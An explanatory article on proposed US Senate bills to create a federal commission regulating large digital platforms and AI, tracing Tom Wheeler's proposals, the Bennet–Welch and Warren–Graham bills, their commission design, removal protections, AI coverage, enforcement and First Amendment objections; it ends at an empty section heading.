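# Bills for an independent federal digital platform commission covering AI

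## Tom Wheeler's case for a new digital regulator

Two US Senate bills, the Digital Platform Commission Act and the Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act, would each create a federal commission to regulate large online platforms, such as search engines, social networks and online marketplaces, and the algorithms and AI systems those platforms run. Michael Bennet, a Colorado Democrat, introduced the first bill in 2022 and a revised version with Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, in 2023. Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, introduced the second in July 2023.

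Neither bill has become law. Bennet and Welch reintroduced theirs in September 2026, as Keith reported in *Sens. Welch, Bennet Bill Would Create ‘Digital FCC’* (2026). Three months earlier, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in Trump v. Slaughter that President Trump acted lawfully when he fired a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) without cause, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). That ruling undercuts the usual legal method of keeping a commission independent of the White House.

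Much of the thinking behind both bills comes from Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) under President Obama from 2013 to 2017. He has argued since 2020 that the agencies Congress created for railways, factories and telephone networks cannot oversee digital companies, and that Congress should create a new one.

### Independent commissions and the agencies that exist now

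An executive department, such as the Justice Department, has a single head whom the President appoints and can dismiss for any reason or none (at-will removal). An independent regulatory commission has several members who serve fixed terms. The President usually picks them and the Senate confirms them, but the President can dismiss them only for reasons listed in law, such as neglect of duty (for-cause removal), so a commissioner can vote against the President's wishes and keep the job. Many commissions also have a party cap, which limits how many members can come from one party, so that no President can fill every seat with allies.

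Lawyers judge an agency's independence mainly by whether its leaders are protected from removal. In *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey's Executor but Preserves the Fed's Independence*, the law firm Paul, Weiss defines an independent agency as one whose principal officers Congress has shielded from dismissal for political reasons. By that definition, a body with fixed terms and a limit on how many members can belong to one party, but no protection against dismissal, is not independent.

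The protection matters because these bodies hold so much power. The Regulatory Review's *Independent Agencies Get a Second Opinion* (2026) points out that they write rules with the force of law, investigate breaches and enforce the rules themselves. In the FCC's *Gomez on SCOTUS Decision on Independent Federal Commissions* (2026), FCC commissioner Anna Gomez gave the traditional reason for the arrangement: Congress wanted several members from more than one party, insulated from political pressure, because the FCC decides matters such as who may speak over the public airwaves.

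Federal agencies already have some power over platforms. The FTC and the Justice Department enforce antitrust law, and the FTC can also act against "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", as it did when Facebook did not follow the privacy practices it had described to users. But the FTC has little power to write general rules, so it mostly pursues one company at a time for one kind of abuse. Wheeler made this complaint in *A focused federal agency is necessary to oversee Big Tech*, a Brookings policy brief published during the COVID-19 pandemic. The FCC writes general rules, but for broadcasters, cable operators and telephone companies. The last major communications statute, the Telecommunications Act of 1996, dealt mainly with networks and barely covered the platforms that run on them.

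### The 2020 proposal

The idea of a platform regulator predates Wheeler's proposal. In his 2019 e-book, *The Case for the Digital Platform Act*, Harold Feld, senior vice president of the advocacy group Public Knowledge, called for a law to deal with competition and content moderation online. Public Knowledge launched the book with the Roosevelt Institute, and Wheeler wrote the foreword.

A fuller design followed in August 2020, when *New Digital Realities; New Oversight Solutions in the U.S.* (Wheeler, Verveer and Kimmelman, 2020), from Harvard's Shorenstein Center, proposed a Digital Platform Agency. Phil Verveer had been a lawyer at the FCC and Gene Kimmelman an antitrust counsel at the Justice Department. Axios' *Former government officials argue for a new tech agency* (2020) described all three as Democratic former officials.

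They start with the economics of data. Unlike coal, which a factory can burn only once, data can be reused and shared without being lost, and each use generates new data. Better data makes better products, which bring in more users and still more data, and AI speeds up this cycle. Many online services also become more valuable to each user as others join. Such markets tend to end up with one dominant firm, and the three authors thought new competitors were unlikely to displace it.

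Wheeler and his co-authors wanted vigorous antitrust enforcement but thought it could solve only part of the problem. An antitrust suit comes after the harm and takes years, and the defendant can usually carry on in the meantime. Their example is Ohio v. American Express, which began with a government complaint in October 2010 and ended in the Supreme Court in June 2018. Courts had also narrowed antitrust law since the 1970s under the influence of the Chicago School, a group of scholars who judged market power chiefly by its effect on consumer prices. Even a complete victory in court would do little about privacy, data security, hate speech or misinformation, because those problems lie mostly outside antitrust law.

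In place of case-by-case suits, the authors wanted Congress to write two old common-law duties into statute:

- The duty of care obliges a provider to look for the harm its product may cause and to reduce it. The authors cite MacPherson v. Buick, a 1916 case in which a New York court held a carmaker responsible for a defective wooden wheel that another firm had made.
- The duty to deal obliges the owner of an essential service to serve all comers on fair terms. Medieval ferrymen and innkeepers had such a duty, and in 1860 Congress required telegraph lines to carry messages impartially in the order they arrived. Applied to platforms, the duty would bear on whether a dominant firm must let rival services connect to its own, and on whether it may favour its own products.

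Both duties would fall on firms whose size or social importance makes them systemically significant, and the agency would generally leave small companies alone.

The agency would turn these duties into rules through an approach that Wheeler and his co-authors call risk management, as opposed to micromanagement. It would identify a harm and require firms to reduce it, without dictating how they build their products. *Appendix 3* (2020) to the paper describes a Code Council that would draft the detailed rules. Industry would hold half the seats and representatives of the public the other half. Members would serve staggered three-year terms, and the chair would alternate each year between the two sides.

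A proposal could come from the public, industry, a majority of the Council or the agency itself. Once the agency voted to open a consultation, the Council would have up to six months to gather evidence and recommend a code. The public would then have up to three months to comment. The commissioners would then decide by majority vote whether to adopt the code, reject it or amend it line by line, and would publish their reasons. If the Council failed, or if the agency preferred to act alone, the agency could write its own rule, normally after at least six months. It could fine violators and issue injunctions, and people who suffered damage could bring claims in federal court or before the agency.

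The plan's nine months is shorter than the American Express case took, but the full process could take longer. *Appendix 3* sets no deadline for the commissioners' final decision, and companies could still challenge a finished code in court.

There are precedents for rules that industry drafts and government enforces. Fire and electrical codes work this way in much of the United States. The electricity industry's reliability body wrote voluntary policies until the blackout of 2003, after which Congress provided for mandatory standards under federal supervision. One of the three authors had also helped create a voluntary consumer code for mobile phone companies and was disappointed by it, because every company had a veto over the text and nobody had a good answer when a company later ignored it. The authors therefore insist on an agency that can overrule the Council and punish violations.

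Wheeler, Verveer and Kimmelman proposed an agency led by three commissioners with staggered five-year terms, no more than two of them from the same party, and one serving as chair and chief executive. They wanted people with real experience of digital businesses and warned against the habit of appointing former congressional staff. They called the agency independent, but their passage on its make-up contains no rule about when a President could dismiss a commissioner, which in 2020 probably seemed like a detail for a bill's drafters to settle.

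### From platforms to AI

Wheeler extended the argument to AI in 2023 in Brookings' *Artificial intelligence is another reason for a new digital agency*. He noted that many of the leading AI companies were the same platform companies, and that the same gap in oversight was opening again. He thought trying to stop or slow the technology was futile, and proposed that the new agency work in three steps instead. It would first measure the risk of a particular use, since AI in a video game and AI in national security call for very different treatment. It would then have industry experts and its own experts write a code of conduct for that risk, and decide whether the code was good enough. Finally, it would check compliance and penalise breaches.

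The 2023 description gives the 2020 method in shorter form. It mentions only experts from industry and the agency, omitting the public representatives who held half the seats on the 2020 Code Council.

Wheeler also argued that existing regulators could not make a national AI policy through separate decisions. Each would still have to handle AI in its own field, such as consumer protection for the FTC and finance for the Securities and Exchange Commission. His argument is stronger for general-purpose models, which are used in every sector, than for narrow tools such as credit-scoring software, which a financial regulator may well understand better than a digital one.

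In 2026 Wheeler has written mostly about who sets the rules for AI companies, and less about a new agency. At the G7 summit in June, the heads of several AI companies proposed a common standards body led by the United States. Wheeler replied in Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) that governments should accept if government and civil society have a place in the process and the standards are enforceable. He wanted the standards to cover conduct as well as technical matters, including whether outside developers can connect to a company's models and get the computing power they need. He wanted to follow the example of the international standards on money laundering and bank capital, which countries and banks face serious consequences for ignoring. The article does not call for a new American agency.

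His autumn writing is blunter about voluntary schemes. In September he published *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*. In October he objected that the President's accord with AI companies let them decide how far their own oversight should go (Wheeler, *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, 2026). In November he told an Irish journalist that "we have a lot to learn from the EU", in an interview that also covered the need for a new approach to regulation in the United States (McCarthy, *Ex-US media regulator Tom Wheeler*, 2026).

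### Objections to a new agency

The most practical objection is that the United States already has the laws it needs. In 2026, Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden, wrote an opinion article whose headline refers to "Plenty of Laws on the Books to Check the A.I. Giants" and calls for officials to use them. She discussed the article on NPR (Aslam, Jarenwattananon and Summers, 2026, *Former federal regulator says existing laws already apply to AI*). Khan was arguing for enforcement, not against a new commission, but if she is right, a commission is much less urgent.

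Wheeler had already answered an earlier version of her argument in 2023. He agreed that AI is not exempt from existing laws, but replied that those laws were written for an industrial economy; the FTC's founding statute dates from 1914. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, made much the same reply on 2 December. They compare stretching old laws over new technology to piling hasty patches onto software until nobody can add to it, and they want Congress to establish a new expert agency.

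A related worry is that the new agency would duplicate the FTC's work. Under the 2020 plan, the FTC would keep its antitrust and deception cases, while the new agency would supply expertise for those cases and write the general rules that the FTC mostly cannot. Wheeler added that the FTC has too much else to do, since it is also responsible for funeral homes, robocalls and the labelling of hockey pucks. Congress could instead give the FTC more staff and broader rulemaking power, but Wheeler objects that an old agency brings habits from decades of procedure and precedent to every new task.

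Mark MacCarthy, another advocate of a digital regulator, makes a better argument in Brookings' *Congress eyes establishing a digital regulator* (2023). His example is the right to move one's data from one company to another, and whether a user who leaves a social network may take messages that her friends wrote. European privacy regulators said yes, but barred the receiving company from using the friends' information for its own purposes, such as marketing. A competition regulator might want to allow that use, because the new company needs those friends as customers. MacCarthy thinks that one agency with authority over both privacy and competition would balance the two more coherently than two agencies or a generalist judge.

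MacCarthy concedes a good deal to those who think a new agency would take too long. He writes that Congress may be reluctant to take on the "arduous and expensive task of institution building" and could sensibly give the new duties to the FTC first, then move them to a specialist agency later, perhaps after decades. Wheeler's own precedents for a specialist agency, the FCC and the Securities and Exchange Commission, support this approach. In both cases Congress first gave the work to an existing body and created the specialist agency afterwards.

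Technology executives have warned that regulation will hold back innovation and help China. Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, said that regulating "for the sake of regulating" would have "a lot of unintended consequences", including for national security. Sheryl Sandberg, then at Facebook, said that nobody was going to break up the Chinese companies. Both were speaking about regulation in general. Wheeler answered in his pandemic-era brief that competition at home produces innovation, that large American firms already work in China, and that nobody had proposed making companies ask permission to innovate. The last point is weaker now, because the Warren–Graham bill would require the largest platforms to hold a federal licence.

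Some of the companies have been friendlier to the idea. In Brookings' *Time for a new digital regulatory authority*, Wheeler welcomed a speech in which Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, suggested a digital regulatory agency. He also recalled a hearing at which Peter Welch, then a member of the House, asked Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, whether he would support a new agency for platforms. Zuckerberg replied that it "could be very effective and positive for helping out". The heads of Alphabet and Twitter declined to answer. Wheeler dates the hearing to March 2019, but it was most likely the one in March 2021 at which all three men testified. He saw enlightened self-interest in these endorsements, since one federal regulator would spare the companies a patchwork of state and foreign rules.

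Wheeler called it silly to object that companies may welcome a regulator because they expect to capture it, that is, to bend it to their own interests. He also called the objection hypocritical when it comes from people who oppose regulation anyway. In his view, the worst capture is "the inability to regulate that exists today", which leaves companies to write their own rules.

That reply overlooks that a weak regulator can be worse than none if its approval protects bad conduct from other challenges. A Council with half its seats reserved for industry is also an obvious place for companies to apply pressure. The 2020 design includes safeguards, such as public disclosure of what outsiders submit and the commissioners' power to rewrite or bypass the Council's work, but their effectiveness would depend on how closely the commissioners supervise the Council. One of the models in *Appendix 3*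 is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that polices stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Congress's auditors reviewed that arrangement in 2012, found that the level of supervision had varied, and told the SEC to improve it.

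## The Bennet–Welch bill, 2022 to 2026

In May 2022, Senator Michael Bennet introduced the Digital Platform Commission Act (S. 4201), a bill to create a digital regulator. Peter Welch, then a member of the House, introduced a companion bill, H.R. 7858. Both lapsed when that Congress ended. By then Welch had won a Senate seat, and on 18 May 2023 he and Bennet introduced a revised version, the Digital Platform Commission Act of 2023 (S. 1671). The Senate referred it to the commerce committee, and it lapsed in January 2025.

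The 2023 revision was largely about AI. The sponsors rewrote the definition of "algorithmic process" to make clear that it includes generated content and decision-making, as the law firm Akin Gump explained in *Reintroduction of the Digital Platform Commission Act* (2023), and added provisions on audits and public risk assessments. They also put generative AI into the bill's findings, the opening statements on why Congress should act. According to the new wording, quoted in Axios' *Bennet updates digital agency bill* (2023), generative AI could magnify harms that platforms already cause, including addiction, disinformation, the loss of privacy and the collapse of local journalism.

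Bennet's main argument, which he made to Fox News in September 2023, was that an agency like the FCC or the Food and Drug Administration would not move "at light speed" but could develop "a new common law" for technology companies faster than Congress could (Office of Senator Michael Bennet, *As Tech CEOs Come to Washington, Bennet Pushes For New Federal Body*, 2023).

Both of the bill's sponsors are Democrats, and its only bipartisan feature is its cap on commissioners from one party. Axios expected Republicans who dislike big government to be hard to persuade to support a new agency. One Republican, Lindsey Graham, did support the general idea. In January 2024 he and Elizabeth Warren joined Bennet and Welch in a letter asking the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, for a new agency. The letter mentioned both the Bennet–Welch and Graham–Warren bills without favoring either (Office of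 Senator Michael Bennet, *Bennet, Graham, Warren, Welch Urge Leader Schumer to Establish New Agency*, 2024).

### The 2026 revival

On 23 September 2026 Bennet and Welch announced a version of the bill that goes much further on AI. The headline of their release, carried by Targeted News Service, lists preventing "Catastrophic AI Risk" as a purpose of the agency, ahead of regulating big technology companies. The agency would review frontier models (the most capable AI systems) before their developers release them. It could pause a release that lacked the necessary safeguards and fine a firm up to 15% of its previous year's global revenue.

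The 15% figure was already in the 2023 bill, S. 1671. Review before release is new. The power to pause is also new, because no clause of S. 1671 expressly allows the commission to hold back a model.

The announcement came in a month when the pace of frontier AI dominated technology policy in Washington. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) records that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, and that OpenAI said on 28 September that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns. OpenAI made that decision itself, whereas under the Bennet–Welch plan a federal commission would have had a say in it.

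Accounts of the revival differ on the details. The sponsors' headline refers to a "proposal" for a "Federal Digital Commission", while Keith reported that the senators had reintroduced the Digital Platform Commission Act, with a "Federal Digital Platform Commission". The clauses described from here on come from the 2023 bill, and the sponsors may have changed any of them since.

### The commission

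Under S. 1671, the President would appoint five commissioners with the Senate's consent and choose one as chair. No more than three could belong to the same party, and three would make a quorum. Commissioners would serve five-year terms and could stay on until a successor took office.

The bill does not stagger the first terms. If the Senate confirmed all five commissioners at about the same time, their terms would run out together, and whoever was President that year could replace the whole commission. In 2020, Wheeler and his co-authors had asked for staggered terms.

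S. 1671 also has no for-cause removal clause, yet its supporters regularly describe the commission as independent. Welch said it was time for "an independent agency" when he promoted the bill, according to MeriTalk, and his office used the same word in *Sen. Welch Joins Sens. Bennet, Graham and Warren in Urging Congressional Leadership* (2024). The bill calls the commission "a new Federal body" and uses "independent" only for a panel that would review the commission's work after at least five years and recommend whether to keep it.

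The bill probably lacks a for-cause removal clause because much of it follows the Communications Act of 1934, which created the FCC and has no such clause for FCC commissioners. The bill even keeps the 1934 act's phrase "public interest, convenience, and necessity" and a stray reference to a "licensee," although it does not license anyone. Few people would have worried about copying the omission in 2023, but the Slaughter ruling has since made removal the central question for any new commission.

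The bill does give the commission some independence from the White House on a smaller matter, collecting information. Federal agencies normally need clearance from the President's budget office before they send the same questions to many companies. This commission could collect information from platforms regardless of what the budget office decided.

To prevent conflicts of interest, the bill would bar commissioners and their immediate families from holding shares in companies with a significant stake in the commission's work, and the commission could not waive this rule for its own members. The commission would have to favour technical backgrounds in hiring and keep a research office of at least 20 people. It could also train unpaid volunteers, such as software engineers and data scientists, to watch for violations.

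The bill authorises $100 million for the 2023 fiscal year, $200 million for 2024, $300 million for 2025, $450 million for 2026 and $500 million a year from 2027 to 2032. An authorisation only permits spending, so Congress would still have to approve the money each year, and a hostile Congress could approve much less.

### The Code Council

S. 1671 keeps the Code Council from the 2020 proposal but reduces industry's share of the seats from half to a third. Six of the 18 members would represent platforms, six would come from public-interest groups, universities and similar bodies, and six would be technical experts. Only the platform representatives could work for a company the commission regulates. The commission's chair would appoint all 18 members to staggered three-year terms, subject to the other commissioners' approval.

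The Council would draft codes of conduct and technical standards, including some on algorithmic transparency. The process follows the 2020 plan, but on a different timetable. The Council would take 180 to 360 days to gather evidence and vote on a recommendation, and the commission would then hold a public comment period of 45 to 90 days.

These steps take 225 to 450 days in total before the commissioners begin to decide, and the bill sets no deadline for the decision. The 2020 plan allowed at most six months for the Council's work, but S. 1671 requires at least six. This process is slow for AI products, which developers may replace several times in a year. The commission could avoid the delay by writing a rule without the Council, which the bill allows at any time.

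The commission also could not fill all the Council's seats at the outset. At least three of the industry members must represent systemically important digital platforms, or associations that include them, and no platform has that status until the commission designates it. Before designating any, the commission must complete a rulemaking on what counts as a significant national impact.

### What the bill covers in AI

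S. 1671 defines an algorithmic process broadly, as any "computational process", including one "derived from machine learning" or another AI technique, that uses data to make a decision, generate content, or determine what information a platform's users see and in what order. A credit-scoring model, an image generator and a social media feed would all qualify.

But the commission would regulate digital platforms, and an algorithm matters under the bill mainly because a platform runs it. The strongest AI provisions, in section 5(b), apply only to systemically important platforms. They include:

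- requirements that recommendation systems and other algorithmic processes be "fair, transparent, and without harmful, abusive, anticompetitive, or deceptive bias";
- requirements for auditing and accountability, and for explainability, which means being able to give an understandable account of why a system produced a result;
- regular public assessments of how harmful content spreads on the platform, including through its algorithms, and of what the company is doing about it;
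- disclosures that would allow the commission to supervise the platform, outside auditors to check its risk assessments, and trusted researchers to study it.

Within 180 days of the Senate confirming a third commissioner, the commission would have to "determine whether to promulgate rules" on these, but it could reject all of them. The commissioners would therefore decide whether certain platforms must carry out audits and risk assessments, though Akin Gump described the revised bill as requiring them.

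The next subsection shows that the drafters knew how to write a firm duty. Within the same 180 days the commission "shall" establish an age-appropriate design code, meaning rules on product design and data use to protect children. It must also begin work on standards for verifying users' ages. The bill does not limit either to AI, although The Hill's *Colorado senator proposes special regulator for Big Tech and AI* described both as standards "for AI". The commission would choose which companies the design code covers.

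### A company that offers only a chatbot

Suppose a company's only product is a chatbot that answers questions and drafts text for the public. Whether the commission could regulate it depends first on how S. 1671 defines a digital platform. The bill defines one as an online service that acts as an intermediary for interactions between users, "and" between users and either outside sellers or the service itself. The last category includes "content primarily generated by algorithmic processes", which fits a chatbot well. Nextgov's *Senators Introduce Bill to Create Digital and AI Oversight Agency* (2023) also counted AI providers among the bill's targets.

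Read strictly, the word "and" means that a platform must also connect its users with one another, which a plain chatbot does not do. The sponsors more likely meant to list the kinds of interaction that count, since the strict reading would also exclude an online shop with no customer reviews. A company that wanted to escape the commission's jurisdiction could still make a respectable argument for the strict reading in court.

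If the chatbot is a digital platform, the commission could apply its general rules to it, unless the company is small enough for the bill's small-business exemption. To bring it under section 5(b), the commission would also have to designate it as systemically important. Section 10 requires the commission to designate a platform that meets four tests:

- It is open to the public on one side.
- It has "significant engagement among users", for example through groups or shared posts.
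- It does business mainly across state or national borders.
- It has significant economic, social or political effects nationwide. The commission would define these by rule, and could take into account market power, the number of daily users and influence over the news.

A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users would easily pass three of these tests but probably fail the one on engagement among users, because people talk to the chatbot and not to each other. The drafters seem to have had social networks in mind. A search engine would probably fail the same test, although the bill's definition of an algorithmic process names search rankings. The commission might argue that section 10 lists the platforms it must designate without forbidding it to add others, but the section gives no other grounds for designation. A company could also inadvertently make its chatbot qualify by adding group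 chats or a public feed of users' creations.

Without designation, the company would avoid the audits, public risk assessments and annual reports that the commission can demand from systemically important platforms. It would also avoid a special rule for mergers large enough to require notification under existing antitrust law. When a designated platform buys another company or agrees to a takeover in a deal of that size, the commission would advise the FTC and the Justice Department. Both agencies would have to give its advice "substantial weight", and could use it as a basis for rejecting a deal that broke no antitrust law.

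### Training and internal use

The bill contains even less about models that the public cannot use. Training a model is a computational process, but its immediate result is a set of numbers inside the model. The definition of an algorithmic process also refers to processes "derived from" machine learning, which suggests the finished system. A model that a company uses internally to write its own code generates content, so it probably is an algorithmic process. But it is not an online service that connects users with anything, so on its own it would not be a digital platform.

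Section 14 of S. 1671 would give the commission one way to examine models in development. It allows the commission to inquire into how platforms run their business, follow technical developments, and demand "full and complete information" from platforms and the companies that control them. The commission could therefore ask a company with a popular chatbot about the models it was training. Ordering the company to stop training them would be much harder to justify under the 2023 text, and a laboratory that offered no online service could refuse to answer. The sponsors' 2026 proposal to pre-clear frontier models would close part of this gap, because review would begin before a model reached the public. Whether it would cover a model that a developer kept for its own use depends on what counts as a release.

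### Enforcement

Under S. 1671, if the commission believed that a company had violated the act or was about to, it could order the company to stop or to compensate victims. The commission or the Attorney General could ask a federal district court to enforce the order. The commission could also impose civil penalties for knowing violations. Each day of a continuing violation would count separately, but the penalties for a year could not exceed 15% of the platform's global revenue in the previous year.

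The bill leaves some doubt about which revenue the 15% cap applies to. It defines a digital platform as a service, so a conglomerate could argue that the cap applies only to the revenue of the service that broke the rules. The headline of the 2026 release refers to a "firm's" revenue. If the new text uses the same word, the cap would apply to the whole firm's revenue.

Anyone who claimed that a platform had damaged them could also sue in federal court or complain to the commission, and state attorneys general could sue on behalf of their residents. The commission could not dismiss a complaint merely because the complainant had suffered no direct damage, and it would have to finish any investigation into whether a practice was lawful within 180 days of the complaint. With large platforms, that could mean many investigations at once. A company that lost before the commission would have 30 days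 to appeal to the federal appeals court for either the District of Columbia or the circuit where it resides, and would probably choose whichever it thought more likely to rule for it.

Under the bill, companies would still face the differing state rules that Wheeler thought they wanted to escape. The bill has no general clause overriding state law, and only bars state commissions from continuing to enforce a rule that the federal commission has decided not to apply.

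### The free-speech objection

The provisions on harmful content raise a constitutional problem. S. 1671 never defines "harmful content". Its findings list disinformation and hate speech among the harms that platforms cause, and the First Amendment protects much of both from government punishment. A commission in which the President's party can hold three of the five seats would decide what platforms must assess. Even if the commission never ordered a company to delete a post, the company might remove lawful posts to be safe, because it would have to publish its efforts against harmful content and the commission could fine it.

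Courts have given this objection some support. In Moody v. NetChoice (2024), the Supreme Court's majority wrote that a platform engages in its own expression when it selects and arranges other people's posts. That year, a federal appeals court continued to block the part of California's age-appropriate design code that required companies to assess and reduce the risk of children seeing harmful material. The court thought this requirement probably violated the First Amendment. The risk assessments in section 5(b) closely resemble it.

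The sponsors reply in the bill's tenth finding that the federal government has long regulated communications in ways "consistent with the First Amendment" to promote a diversity of viewpoints and protect citizens' ability to communicate with each other. One of the commission's stated purposes is a "robust and competitive marketplace of ideas". They could add that the risk assessments require disclosure rather than deletion, and that the commission may decide not to require the assessments.

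The historical part of this reply is weaker than it sounds. The Supreme Court allowed closer regulation of broadcasters partly because the airwaves have room for only a few of them, and in 1997, in Reno v. ACLU, it declined to extend that reasoning to the internet. A finding also does not limit what an agency may do. The Communications Act, which the drafters followed closely elsewhere, expressly denies the FCC any power of censorship over broadcasts. S. 1671 has no equivalent clause, and adding one would answer part of the objection with little effect on the rest of the bill.

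## The Warren–Graham bill of 2023

Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham introduced the *Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act of 2023*, S. 2597, on 27 July 2023. It is much tougher than the Bennet–Welch bill, S. 1671, which leaves most of the rules to a commission. The Warren–Graham bill writes dozens of duties and prohibitions into the statute itself and would require the largest platforms to hold a federal licence.

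The two sponsors gave different reasons for the bill. In *Warren, Graham Unveil Bipartisan Bill to Rein in Big Tech* (2023), a release from her office, Senator Elizabeth Warren said that large technology companies had exploited personal data, threatened national security and "stomped out competition". Graham cited suicides among bullied children, human trafficking and the exploitation of minors, and wanted a commission that could punish the companies responsible. The release does not mention AI. In a New York Times article excerpted in AllSides' *Senators Graham and Warren Take Aim at Big Tech, Propose New Agency*, the senators wrote that piecemeal efforts had failed and that meaningful change had to be "structural".

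The Senate referred the bill to the Judiciary Committee on the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act of 2023* (2023) lists no later action. The bill lapsed in January 2025. Both senators were still promoting it in January 2024, and there is no clear sign that either has reintroduced or disowned it since.

### The commission and its removal clause

S. 2597 would create a five-member "independent regulatory commission" with the same party cap and quorum as the Bennet–Welch bill. Unlike that bill, it would protect commissioners from dismissal by allowing the President to remove one "only for neglect of duty or malfeasance in office".

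The FTC's statute lists a third ground for removal, inefficiency, and omits the word "only". Inefficiency is the vaguest of the three, and a President could stretch it to cover a commissioner whose policies seemed wasteful, so the bill protects commissioners slightly more. Congress had used wording similar to the bill's before, for the National Labor Relations Board. The Slaughter ruling has since put all such clauses in serious doubt.

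Unlike S. 1671, the bill staggers the first five commissioners' terms, at one, two, three, four and five years. Through a drafting error, these terms run from the bill's enactment, but the part that creates the commission takes effect a year later, so the one-year term would end on the day the commission came into being.

If a seat stayed empty for more than 90 days after the President first sent the Senate a nominee, the President could appoint an acting commissioner for up to 210 days without the Senate's consent. This would keep the commission working when the Senate stalled, but it would also let a President install allies whom the Senate would not confirm. The bill does not make clear whether the removal clause protects acting commissioners. With only three members present, two votes could decide a case.

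The bill authorises $500 million a year and lets the commission spend any money from penalties and settlements that it does not return to consumers. The maximum fine on a company with $100 billion in revenue would be $15 billion, or 30 years of the authorised budget. That money would largely protect the commission from a hostile Congress, but it would also give the commission a financial reason to seek large fines.

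### Which AI companies the bill covers

The bill defines an algorithm much as S. 1671 defines an algorithmic process, beginning with a "computational process derived from machine learning, statistics, or other data processing" or AI techniques. The definition covers the process "as it evolves over time, not just at its original point of creation". A developer that updates its product therefore could not argue that its duties applied only to the version it first released.

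Two other definitions determine which companies the commission could regulate. A "platform" is a website, app, digital assistant or other digital service that lets users post or interact with content, helps others trade, or answers "searches or queries that access or display a large volume of information". Lenhart (2023), in *Senators Propose a Licensing Agency For AI and Other Digital Things*, thought the last of these would probably include generative AI tools. Because a service has to do only one of these things to qualify, a company that offers only a chatbot would find it much harder to escape this definition than the one in S. 1671.

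A "covered entity" is, roughly, any business of any size under the FTC's jurisdiction that collects, processes or transfers personal data. Banks and airlines also count. Personal data means information from platform activity that someone could link to a person or device, excluding publicly available information. Training a model on public web pages would not make a developer a covered entity, but keeping its users' conversations would. As Lenhart noted, it is unclear whether the definition covers nonprofit developers, because the FTC has only partial jurisdiction over nonprofits.

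### What an AI developer would have to do

Most of the duties on covered entities are in title IV, the privacy title. Several would affect AI developers directly:

- **Loyalty.** A company may not design technology in a way that "substantially conflicts with the best interests" of a person using its platform.
- **Care.** It may not "design or employ services or algorithms" in a way that causes, or is likely to cause, physical, economic, relational or reputational injury, serious psychological injury, or discrimination.
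- **Mitigation.** It must reduce heightened risks such as the promotion of self-harm and addiction-like use. It must also let users limit their time on the platform and opt out of recommendations based on personal data, with the most protective settings on by default.
- **Data.** It must state a specific purpose for using personal data and may not use the data in ways incompatible with that purpose, so it could not collect conversations to answer questions and then quietly train a new model on them. People could also have their stored data deleted. Companies would probably dispute whether a trained model "stores" the data that went into it.

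The bill's duty of care is far broader than the one Wheeler took from the common law, because it has no exception for a company that took reasonable precautions. A chatbot that accurately reported a politician's criminal conviction would cause reputational injury, and a hiring tool that correctly rejected an unqualified applicant would arguably cause economic injury. The commission would have to narrow the duty by rule or choose which of a huge number of violations to pursue.

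The duty also applies to the design of algorithms, whether or not the public can use them. Once a company's chatbot made it a covered entity, the commission could argue that the duty extended to a model still in development. The company would reply that Congress meant something narrower, because it put the duty in a title on privacy.

Title IV of the bill binds smaller developers, and so does the competition title's ban on abusive practices, such as taking unreasonable advantage of users' lack of understanding. Lenhart, however, treats title IV as the only part that binds them.

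The largest platforms would also have to label posts generated by software and explain decisions to restrict content, which for a generative AI tool could mean telling users why it had blocked a prompt. They could not favour their own products or force customers to buy one product to get another. In Lenhart's examples, Google might not be allowed to make applications using its language model run faster on its own Android system, and Google, Amazon and Microsoft might have to spin off their cloud businesses.

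### Risks the bill does not address

The bill mentions artificial intelligence by name in only three provisions. One is the definition of an algorithm. Another allows the commission to require the largest platforms to file a notice about AI systems they make available to the public, but doesn't specify what the notice should contain. The third creates a 15-member AI advisory board, with five members from platforms. The board would recommend rules and dissolve after at most 180 days.

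The bill does not require companies to test AI systems for safety before release or to report dangerous capabilities, and it has no provisions on AI systems that evade human control. Lenhart also pointed out that companies would not have to publish details of their training data or give outside researchers access, although the commission's own staff could demand almost any record.

The duty of care fills little of this gap, because a standard based on likely harm works poorly for disasters that are unlikely but enormous. If a model could help a terrorist make a biological weapon, the commission could say that the developer had designed it in a way "likely to cause" physical injury. The developer would answer that such an attack was improbable and that the terrorist, not the model, would be the cause.

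Senate negotiators took up those risks in September 2026 through a different bill. It would let the commerce secretary demand proof that AI developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). The draft would also let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). S. 2597 grants no comparable power to block a release, and it preserves state laws that protect users better than it does. The negotiators also gave the role to a cabinet secretary, whom the President can dismiss at will, rather than to a new commission.

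### Dominant platforms

Only the operator of a "dominant platform" would need a licence. Section 2121 sets different thresholds for publicly traded companies and for others, but in both cases a platform must meet both a threshold for American users and a threshold for size to qualify as dominant.

| | Publicly traded owner | Any other owner |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly users in the United States | 50 million, or 100,000 business users | 25 million, or 75,000 business users |
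| Size | US sales or market value above $550 billion, or 1 billion monthly users worldwide | Assets or operating earnings above $30 billion, or 1 billion monthly users worldwide |

The owner must also be a "critical trading partner", meaning it could cut other businesses off from their customers or from a tool they need. A developer whose model runs inside other companies' products would probably qualify, but one that offered a chatbot only to consumers might not.

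These thresholds measure a company's reach and wealth, so a small laboratory with an exceptionally dangerous model would not need a licence. A company could also fall below the thresholds by going public, because they are higher for public companies. A private developer with 30 million American users and $40 billion in assets could be designated dominant, but if it went public at a valuation of $400 billion, it could ask the commission to lift the designation. The bill forbids companies to avoid designation deliberately, but they have many other reasons to go public. The commission could raise the thresholds but not lower them below the levels in the bill.

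### How the licence works

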